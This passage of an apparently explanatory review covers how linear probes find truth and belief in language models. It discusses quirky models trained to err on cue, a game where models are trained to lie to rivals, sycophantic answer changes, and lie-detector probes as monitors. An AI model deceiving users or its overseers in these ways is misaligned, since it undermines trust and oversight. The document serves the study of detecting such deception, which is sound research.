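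They tested the last two criteria together. They gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted the activations at its last token, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on random words of the same length. The standardised difference between the two effects was 0.439 for their "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference between averages that Marks and Tegmark use. A probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation reached 0.411 but transferred poorly to other topics. A direction can therefore influence the output without being a good general classifier of truth.

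The third class solves only part of the problem. Invented names reasonably represent things a model has never encountered, but the "true" and "false" labels still come from databases of facts. A small model may have learned as little about the real town of Dharān as about the invented Staakess. The method also uses conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of labels and guarantees how often a set includes the correct one. The correct label is the one the experimenters assigned, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the model believes.

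In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe depends on which class the "neither" statements are assigned to. They used 21 models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then moved some of the "neither" statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and counted how many actually true statements it no longer classified as true. The median losses stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

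This shows that the probe's boundary around ordinary truths doesn't change under some odd labelling. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs are stable, because the model and its activations didn't change. It also doesn't show that the probe kept measuring the same property, since a probe could learn "true or invented" and still classify every real truth correctly.

Dies and colleagues also put 100 of the "neither" statements in the prompt and asked the models about true statements. When the added statements were about invented cities, the median model stopped affirming just over half of the truths about cities that it had affirmed before. When they were about fictional places such as Bikini Bottom, it stopped affirming 27%. These figures are much larger than the probe's, but the probe experiment changed the training labels, while this one changed what the model read.

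### Why can a probe be more accurate than the model's answers?

Probes are often more accurate than the answers the model gives when asked directly. One explanation is that the model represents the correct answer internally but outputs a different one. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and factual claims to judge true or false (CREAK).

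| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, asked directly | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, asked directly | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

If the models had been hiding what they knew, there should have been many questions on which the probe was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of these only in CREAK, where the probes also made many errors of their own. On the other datasets, when the probe and the answer disagreed, one of them usually had low confidence. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, since their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its direct answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

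The comparison also favoured the probes, which had learned from many labelled examples of each kind of question, while the models received none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's own improved on the probe alone in four of the six cases, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%. These gains suggest the model's answers draw on information the probe misses.

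Neither model is typical of current assistants, and Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt template per experiment. They suspect that a better prompt would change the results, especially on CREAK, where the direct answers were near chance. Confident disagreement may well be more common in current models. But if a probe has had labelled examples to learn from and the model hasn't, the probe's higher accuracy isn't enough to show that the model's beliefs differ from its answers.

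### How far do truth directions carry?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of subject matter in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote or adapted five sets of statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one set transferred well to the other four.

The probes failed on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke the user's expectation. On the second dataset, a probe that tracked the facts perfectly would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the expectation would have scored near 1. These probes tracked neither reliably. A later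 section discusses compliance as an explanation.

A single probe trained on all the sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that there is a general truth direction, even though training on one subject doesn't find it, and that there are narrower directions alongside it. To find the narrower ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe worked on its own subject but was close to chance on the others.

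The model may make little use of the general direction. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues shifted the activations along different directions while the model processed factual questions. The subject-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test questions were all factual, which favoured directions found in factual data. But the result fits one explanation they suggest, that the general direction is a mixture of narrower directions and the model uses only the narrower ones. If so, the general probe would fail the requirement that a model use whatever we call its belief.

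Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and made the task harder. A probe trained on claims about which of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

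Such failures count against a belief probe only if the model can work out the answer. If it can't count the German cities in the list, it has no belief for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's answers, so we can't say how often this happened. But the score of 0.82 shows that the activations held information that the transferred probe missed.

Poulis and colleagues found that instructions had a large effect even on easy facts. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions they found for simple facts were almost at right angles to the ones they had found without the question. Probes trained without the question also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added, although asking whether Paris is in France shouldn't change whether a model believes it.

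The question sometimes helped, too. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when the question was left out, but had a mean AUROC of 0.96 when it was included. Perhaps the question makes the model evaluate a statement that it would otherwise only process as text. But the activations at the end of "Answer:" also reflect the model's upcoming reply, and a probe trained on facts may be detecting that.

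### What wide transfer supports

The best reply to these objections is that a probe tied to some accident of its training set shouldn't transfer as widely as these do. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", without instructing the model to judge them. At layer 25, the probe had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negations and combined claims. The sums and the city statements share almost no vocabulary, and a preference for encyclopedic style or textbook claims wouldn't explain the result. The transfer is much easier to explain if the model represents something like correctness in both cases.

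Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and used it to select from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe rated more likely true than false. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on the simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Transfer across negation improves in more capable models, which also fits a belief interpretation, since those models are more likely to believe the facts in the probe's training set.

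These results make it likely that capable models represent something truth-like, and that simple probes can find it. They are weaker evidence that this representation is belief, partly because some of the transfer is to sentences labeled true for reasons other than real-world facts. In the data that Ying and colleagues use, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true, while Dies and colleagues label such statements "neither". "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true in the ethics set because it describes good conduct, whether or not anyone did it. A probe that transfers from facts about the world to both kinds of sentence may be detecting something broader than belief, such as whether a sentence meets the standard for its subject.

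Another possibility is that the probe learns common opinion. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between what people widely accept and what is objectively true. Testing a probe on more subjects won't separate the two if the facts in every subject are well settled.

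## What does a probe trained on the model's own answers learn?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that experimenters' labels are a poor proxy for what a model knows. Researchers can instead take the labels from the model's output, and what a probe learns then depends on what they record about that output.

Suppose three models answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times each, with some randomness in the choice of words.

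| The ten answers | Most frequent answer | Semantic entropy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | Canberra | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sydney 10 | Sydney | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney 5, Canberra 3, Melbourne 2 | Sydney | 1.03 | 0.3 |

The most frequent answer shows what a model tends to say. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, which is a sign of how confident the model is. The share of correct answers depends on both the model's answers and the known facts used to grade them. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital has the same semantic entropy as one that always names Canberra, but a lower share of correct answers than one that wavers between the two.

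### The answer the model is about to give

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can test whether a probe predicts the answer before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked two-option questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon. They then let the model reason and answer, and used its answer as the label whether or not it was correct. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those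 it went on to answer "no", computed from 500 training examples.

Nothing in the prompts favoured either answer, so these labels come close to a neutral-answer key, although the researchers sampled only one answer per question. On 500 new examples per task, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social acts, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. The low scores for logic make sense, because the models gained the most from reasoning on that task and often had not worked out the answer by the colon. On anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was 67% accurate, yet its probe's AUROC was 0.988. A probe that tracked the facts would have scored about 0.67 against that model's answers, so this probe seems to have learned to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

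Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations while the models reasoned. This flipped correct answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, the model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction therefore influences the output, but so would a direction that encoded only "answer yes". A model committed to an answer might also produce false support for it without believing it.

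*Reasoning Theater* tracks the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. It compares its attention probes with two other ways of predicting the model's final choice. One interrupts the model and makes it choose at once. The other has a second model read the reasoning so far and name the answer if the first model has settled on one in the text.

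On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice accurately from the start, well before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. DeepSeek-R1 apparently settled on its answers to the easier questions before writing most of its reasoning, but on the harder ones the reasoning helped produce the answer.

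The result depends on the kind of probe, since linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance in the same study. A blog post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, reports similar failures for Gemma-3 27B, where linear probes predicted little until the last 40 tokens of reasoning chains that averaged 260 tokens. The post concludes that the model's belief emerges late, but its labels are the correct answers rather than the model's own. The difficulty of the questions or the limits of single-token probes could plausibly explain the late signal.

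Probes can predict a model's decision more easily near the end of its reasoning, but their success there is less informative because the activations can by then contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a classifier that saw only text predicted a model's decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Probes were not statistically better than this classifier until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and they reached 0.976 at the end.

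Researchers can also label when the model settles on an answer, rather than which answer it gives. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after each step, samples an answer, and labels the step by whether the model has no guess, an interim guess or its final guess. A probe trained on these labels found the point of commitment in several model families without the repeated sampling. Its output measures how settled the answer is, not whether it is true.

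### How far the answers agree in meaning

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict a model's uncertainty. For each question they stored the activations from one low-randomness answer, then sampled ten more answers at higher randomness. A separate language model grouped the answers that entailed each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

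H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

For the wavering model in the Australian example, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and H is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. They didn't need to know the correct answers for this step.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly less well on activations taken before the model began to answer. Some of this success came from the form of the question. The probes for Llama-2-7B scored very high on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising that a question is yes-or-no.

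Kossen and colleagues compared these entropy probes with accuracy probes, which they trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They tested how well both kinds detected incorrect answers. On the datasets used in training, the two kinds performed about equally, with average differences between −2.0 and +2.8 AUROC points. On new datasets, the entropy probes did better for every model.

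| Model | Answers | Entropy probe's advantage in AUROC points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

They suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on the grading. Accuracy probes may also learn which subjects the model does badly on, which is of little use on a new dataset. Whatever the explanation, probes trained on labels from the outputs alone were better than accuracy probes even at predicting agreement with the facts.

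This is good evidence about detecting errors, but it doesn't show that output labels give a better measure of belief. Both probes were scored on correctness, and neither identifies the proposition that a model believes. Low entropy indicates, at most, that the model has some settled answer.

The models in this comparison are now old, and later work has mostly reduced the computation needed for semantic entropy or applied it elsewhere. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates it with 41% fewer samples on average, and *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses entropy probes on models that answer from retrieved documents. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims. It samples 25 responses, classifies each one as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards the claim, and computes the entropy of the three proportions. This brings the measure closer to belief in a particular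 proposition, but the entropy is zero both when all 25 responses support the claim and when all 25 contradict it.

### When facts grade the model's answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know", and its target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled for each trivia question. They trained the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) isn't a probe of an unchanged model.

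P(IK), trained only on trivia with a 52-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on Python programming and 0.606 on story completion. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

A model could predict its own correctness well by learning which questions are hard for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text. On the trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The predictions therefore depend partly on the particular model, but the differences are small. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controls for difficulty by balancing the problems, and still finds that linear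 probes can predict correctness from the first few tokens of reasoning.

Even a perfect prediction of whether a model's answers are correct wouldn't measure what the model knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three-quarters of the time without knowing which numbers are composite.

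Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed their labels to separate knowledge of an answer from general uncertainty. If researchers grade a model's answers, most of the wrong ones come from questions it can't answer, so a probe may learn to recognise those questions. If researchers write the wrong answers themselves, a probe may learn that the model gives them low probability. *Inside-Out* instead used a filtered key, keeping questions where the model's top answer was correct and pairing that answer with a wrong one that the same model produced at high randomness. The paper didn't test whether the other two methods would have caused these problems.

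They paired each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and measured knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a method scored the correct answer higher. For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of producing it ranked three pairs correctly. Scoring each by the probability that the model would call it correct when asked ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

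Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions each, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best other method for every model and type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model's probability of producing the correct answer must have been very low in those cases, so it can't explain the probe's ranking.

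The researchers removed overlaps between the training and test facts, so the probe could hardly have learned from its labels who was married to whom, and the information must have come from the model. But the comparison is uneven in the same way as Liu and colleagues', because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions and the prompts included no examples. The results also don't show that the model uses the information as a belief. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

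### Does such a probe add anything to asking?

A critic can object that training a probe on a model's answers is circular. If the probe always reproduces the answers, the researcher could have just asked the model. If the probe sometimes differs, each difference counts as an error because the probe is scored against those answers, so the score can't show that the probe found a belief the answer failed to express.

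The results so far give this objection some support. In *Reasoning Theater*, interrupting the model and asking for its choice revealed the same early commitment as the probes did. Kossen and colleagues found that the entropy of ten sampled answers detected errors better than their probe did. In both cases, the probe's clearest advantage was that it required less computation. Kossen and colleagues' probe needs no extra answers, and in *Reasoning Theater*, stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Inside-Out* is better evidence that a probe can find something that asking the model misses, but its labels depend on facts as well as the model's answers.

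The probe also inherits any systematic falsehood in the answers. Sampling more answers won't remove a misconception that the model repeats every time, and semantic entropy won't reveal it, because that measure uses only the model's outputs. This is a fault in a belief probe only if the model doesn't believe the falsehood, which we can't determine from the labels alone.

The wording of a question can also change the model's answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another example, a model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, then gave a detailed wrong answer to the other form. A probe trained on answers to one form would also learn that form's peculiarities.

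### Using the probe where the model answers differently

The best reply to the circularity objection is that researchers can train a probe in one context and use it in another. They fit it on the model's neutral answers, then apply it in a context that pressures the model to say something false. If the probe's output still matches the neutral answer, it provides information that asking the model in that context would not.

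Let h(x, c) be the activations for proposition x in context c. Training chooses w and b so that w·h(x, c₀) + b predicts the model's answer in a neutral context c₀. The researcher then calculates w·h(x, c₁) + b in a context c₁ where the model answers differently. The result measures belief only if the transfer assumption holds, which is that w picks out the belief rather than the forthcoming answer and that the activations encode belief in the same way in both contexts.

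Adding neutral examples can't establish the first part. When nothing pushes the model either way, its belief and its forthcoming answer usually agree, so a probe for either one fits the labels. When the model is under pressure to say something false, a belief probe's score should stay the same, while an answer probe's score should follow the false statement. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question to simple factual statements turned the truth direction by almost a right angle, so the second part isn't safe to assume either.

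Some scores behave sensibly in contexts that were absent from training. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of uncertainty also fell, although its training included no such passages. Kadavath and colleagues' model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state had established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and 78% after they added an article about Idaho's. But a helpful passage changes both what the model has reason to believe and what it will say, in the same direction, so these tests don't show whether a score would change if a threat changed only what the model said.

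Another experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that a model's final answer can differ from its early one. They replaced the models' reasoning with versions containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases tested, all of which it had originally answered correctly. A probe at the colon before the reasoning would have given the same score as before, because later text can't affect earlier activations. But a threat or an instruction to lie usually comes before the colon, where it can change the activations that the probe reads.

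To test the transfer assumption, researchers therefore need cases where the model's answer changes but they have independent reason to think its belief does not. Without that, a change in the probe's score could mean that the probe tracked the answer, that the activations encode belief differently in that context, or that the belief changed.

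## What can be learned where the facts and the model's answers disagree?

Most test items can't show whether a probe follows the facts or the model's beliefs, because the two agree on most items. Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 propositions in a neutral context, and it answers 80 correctly. Assume that these answers are its beliefs, so 80 of the beliefs are true and 20 are false. The table gives the scores of a probe that always matches the model's belief and a probe that always matches the truth.

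| Items scored | Key | Perfect belief tracker | Perfect truth tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Fact key | 80% | 100% |
| All 100 | Answer key | 100% | 80% |
| The 80 on which the keys agree | Either | 100% | 100% |
| The 20 on which they differ | Fact key | 0% | 100% |
| The 20 on which they differ | Answer key | 100% | 0% |

The 80 agreed items also don't show which key an imperfect probe follows more closely. Suppose the probe gets a of them right and matches the model's answers on b of the other 20. It then matches the answer key on a + b items and the fact key on a + 20 − b. The first count minus the second is 2b − 20, which does not depend on a. A probe that scores 85% on both keys must therefore match the model on exactly 10 of the 20 disputed items, the average expected from random guessing.

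With only twenty items, a probe that guesses at random could easily match the model's answers on anywhere from 6 to 14 of them. Disagreements also become rarer as models improve. If a model answers 98% of the propositions correctly, a researcher who wants 25 disagreements needs about 1,250 propositions.

### What a filtered key leaves out

A filtered key, like those of von Klinski and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues, keeps only the 80 items on which the facts and the model's answers agree, so both perfect probes score 100%. Studies of lie detection often use such keys because dropping the questions the model gets wrong avoids having to decide how to label an honest mistake. The remaining labels are correct whether a lie is defined by the facts or by the model's belief.

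A test with a filtered key contains no honest mistakes, so a detector of false statements and a detector of disbelieved statements get the same score on it, although they would behave very differently in use. Suppose a deployed assistant makes 1,000 statements, of which 10 are lies and 100 are honest mistakes. If the lies are all false, a perfect detector of falsehood flags 110 statements, only one in eleven of them a lie, while a perfect detector of disbelief flags just the 10 lies.

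Researchers can avoid the problem with little extra work. They have to collect the model's neutral answers to filter the questions, so they could also score the probe on the questions they drop and report that result separately.

### Training a model to err on cue

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose we train a system to answer questions about what a more capable model knows, using questions that people can check. The system may learn to report what the model knows or to simulate what a person would say. Both strategies score perfectly as long as the people are right. They give different answers when a person would be mistaken and the model knows better, but in those cases the labels people write are wrong.

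Even a few wrong labels matter because they can be concentrated among the disagreements, which are the informative items. If two labels in the 100-proposition example are wrong and the model answers both propositions correctly, both are among the 20 disagreements. The error rate is then 2% across all the labels and 10% among the disagreements.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created cases where a model's answer differs from a known correct answer. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-option questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15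 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52.

The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. For this comparison they scored only the items on which Alice and Bob give different answers, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe matches Alice's answers and 0 means it matches Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give.

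The choice of layer therefore matters, and Mallen and colleagues propose a way to choose one without looking at Bob's prompts. For each layer, they measure how far the probe's AUROC on new items from the training context exceeds 0.5. They then take the earliest layer where this margin is at least 95% of the largest margin at any layer.

In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 against the correct answers. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, seldom switched to predicting the model's output but was less accurate overall. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained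 on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on everything.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while it outputs a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find the correct answer. It doesn't show whether the probe tracks belief or truth, because Alice's answers are both the facts and what the model says when nothing in the prompt calls for an error. It also isn't always clear that the model contradicts a belief when it answers as Bob. Some of the prompts ask "Does Bob think that…", and a model can answer that question as trained without taking a view of its own.

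### When two labels coincide in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines why a probe trained on cases where a model tells the truth may fail on cases where it doesn't. The experiments use a game in which the prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give allies the true value and rivals the opposite one.

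With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. If one probe is trained to find the truth and another to find the prescribed answer, using only ally trials, both get the same labels and the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

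In one experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals the false value every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value could therefore still be recovered, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it from probes. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the true value, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that separating the labels accounts for the whole improvement.

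When the labels are identical, a probe doesn't necessarily follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave every rival the same value regardless of the flag, the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. In the models where the probe failed at the final layer, it often worked perfectly at earlier layers, much as Mallen and colleagues found.

The game provides little evidence about belief because the prompt states the value, so a probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model must work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This makes direct copying an unlikely explanation for the probe's success in that version, but none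 of the models deceived reliably in it.

### How often do the labels agree?

Jayabahu also gives a formula for a common way of training lie detectors, in which researchers instruct a model to be honest in half the prompts and deceptive in the other half. The probe learns the label "the instruction was deceptive", while the researchers want to detect "the model lied". On the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, these two labels agree at the rate

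½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. For example, Llama-3.1-8B lied in about 12 of every 100 trials under the honest instruction and 69 of every 100 under the deceptive one. The labels agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction (88 trials) and when it lies under the deceptive one (69 trials). That makes 157 of 200, or 0.785.

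| Model and strength of the deceptive instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to deceive | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, softened | 0% | 89.0% | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 0.785 |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint only | 0% | 3.8% | 0.519 |

Researchers can calculate the rate before they train a probe, by counting the model's lies. They can then use it to work out how large a test they need. To expect 25 trials on which the labels differ, they need 100 trials if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. If the labels always agree, no number of trials is enough. The model in the first row obeys perfectly, which makes it convenient to study, but researchers can't use it to tell whether a probe detects lies or instructions.

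A low agreement rate isn't sufficient either, because the rate is informative only if the test contains both lies and honest answers. In some studies, researchers write the model's response themselves and insert the same harmless text under both instructions. In Jayabahu's version, the inserted text contained no lies, so the agreement rate was exactly 0.5, but a lie detector had nothing to detect.

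### Refit the probe or freeze it?

Researchers who compare a model across several prompts often train a new probe for each one. If the scores differ, either the model's activations have changed or the probes have. Jayabahu tried to separate these explanations using 15 versions of an instruction that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe on one version and applied this "frozen" probe unchanged to the other 14. Probes retrained on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 for the true value on rival trials, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes classified every new ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

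Jayabahu therefore advises researchers to apply one frozen direction across all conditions and report its scores beside those of the retrained probes before concluding that a model's representations have changed. This is sensible advice for testing whether pressure changes the score of a belief probe trained on neutral answers. But a frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so it can fail when a retrained probe can still find the information along another direction. Frozen directions from the game with a stated value fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, although retrained probes reached 1.000.

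Training on both ally and rival trials separates the labels, but it requires examples of deception for which the researcher knows the truth. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have no such examples.

### Honest errors

In both the quirky models and the secret-value game, the model has access to the correct answer when it gives a false one. The most direct way to test whether a probe tracks truth or belief is to use false propositions that the model believes, which a truth probe should reject and a belief probe should accept. There is little evidence from such tests. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, mostly with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but each leaves some doubt about whether the models believed their wrong answers.

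One difficulty is that a wrong answer may be a guess. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that don't. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. For an obscure person, it may name a city with little basis in anything it has learned. The researchers gave 12,293 such prompts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

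For the Llama model, methods that detect errors from internal signals separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The associated errors also resembled correct answers in how strong the activations were at the person's name and in which parts of the model affected the output.

A detector can fail this way and still score well on a test that mixes the two kinds of error. Only 1,406 of the Llama model's 8,787 errors were associated, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.85.

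Cheang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of recall. We would also expect it from a belief probe, which should score a confident mistake as true and a guess lower, but their method of sorting errors fits recall better. The method shows that an answer depends on the name in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model would give the same answer if someone reworded the question, and the model might well answer Honolulu instead.

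Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that models contradict elsewhere. For instance, they asked for a politician born in New York City and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue from its original answer to see whether it would retract it. Across three models and two sets of questions, retraction rates ranged from 1.5% to 26%.

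The researchers trained linear probes on 2,400 quiz answers labelled as correct or incorrect, with no information about retraction. When they applied the probes to the models' own answers, the scores were poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. The probes seem to have picked up something about the model's attitude to its answer, even though they were trained on factual correctness.

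Yang and Jia shifted the models' activations along a direction computed from the same quiz data. When they pushed towards "incorrect", the models retracted over 70% of their answers, and when they pushed towards "correct", the models retracted almost none. The direction might only control whether the model stops writing. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after 74% of its answers to the first set of questions, and the push towards "incorrect" reduced this to 0.2%. So the researchers added the word "is" after each answer to make the model continue. With this change, the push still raised the share of wrong answers the model retracted from 57% to 97%, though half of the answers it retracted under the push were correct.

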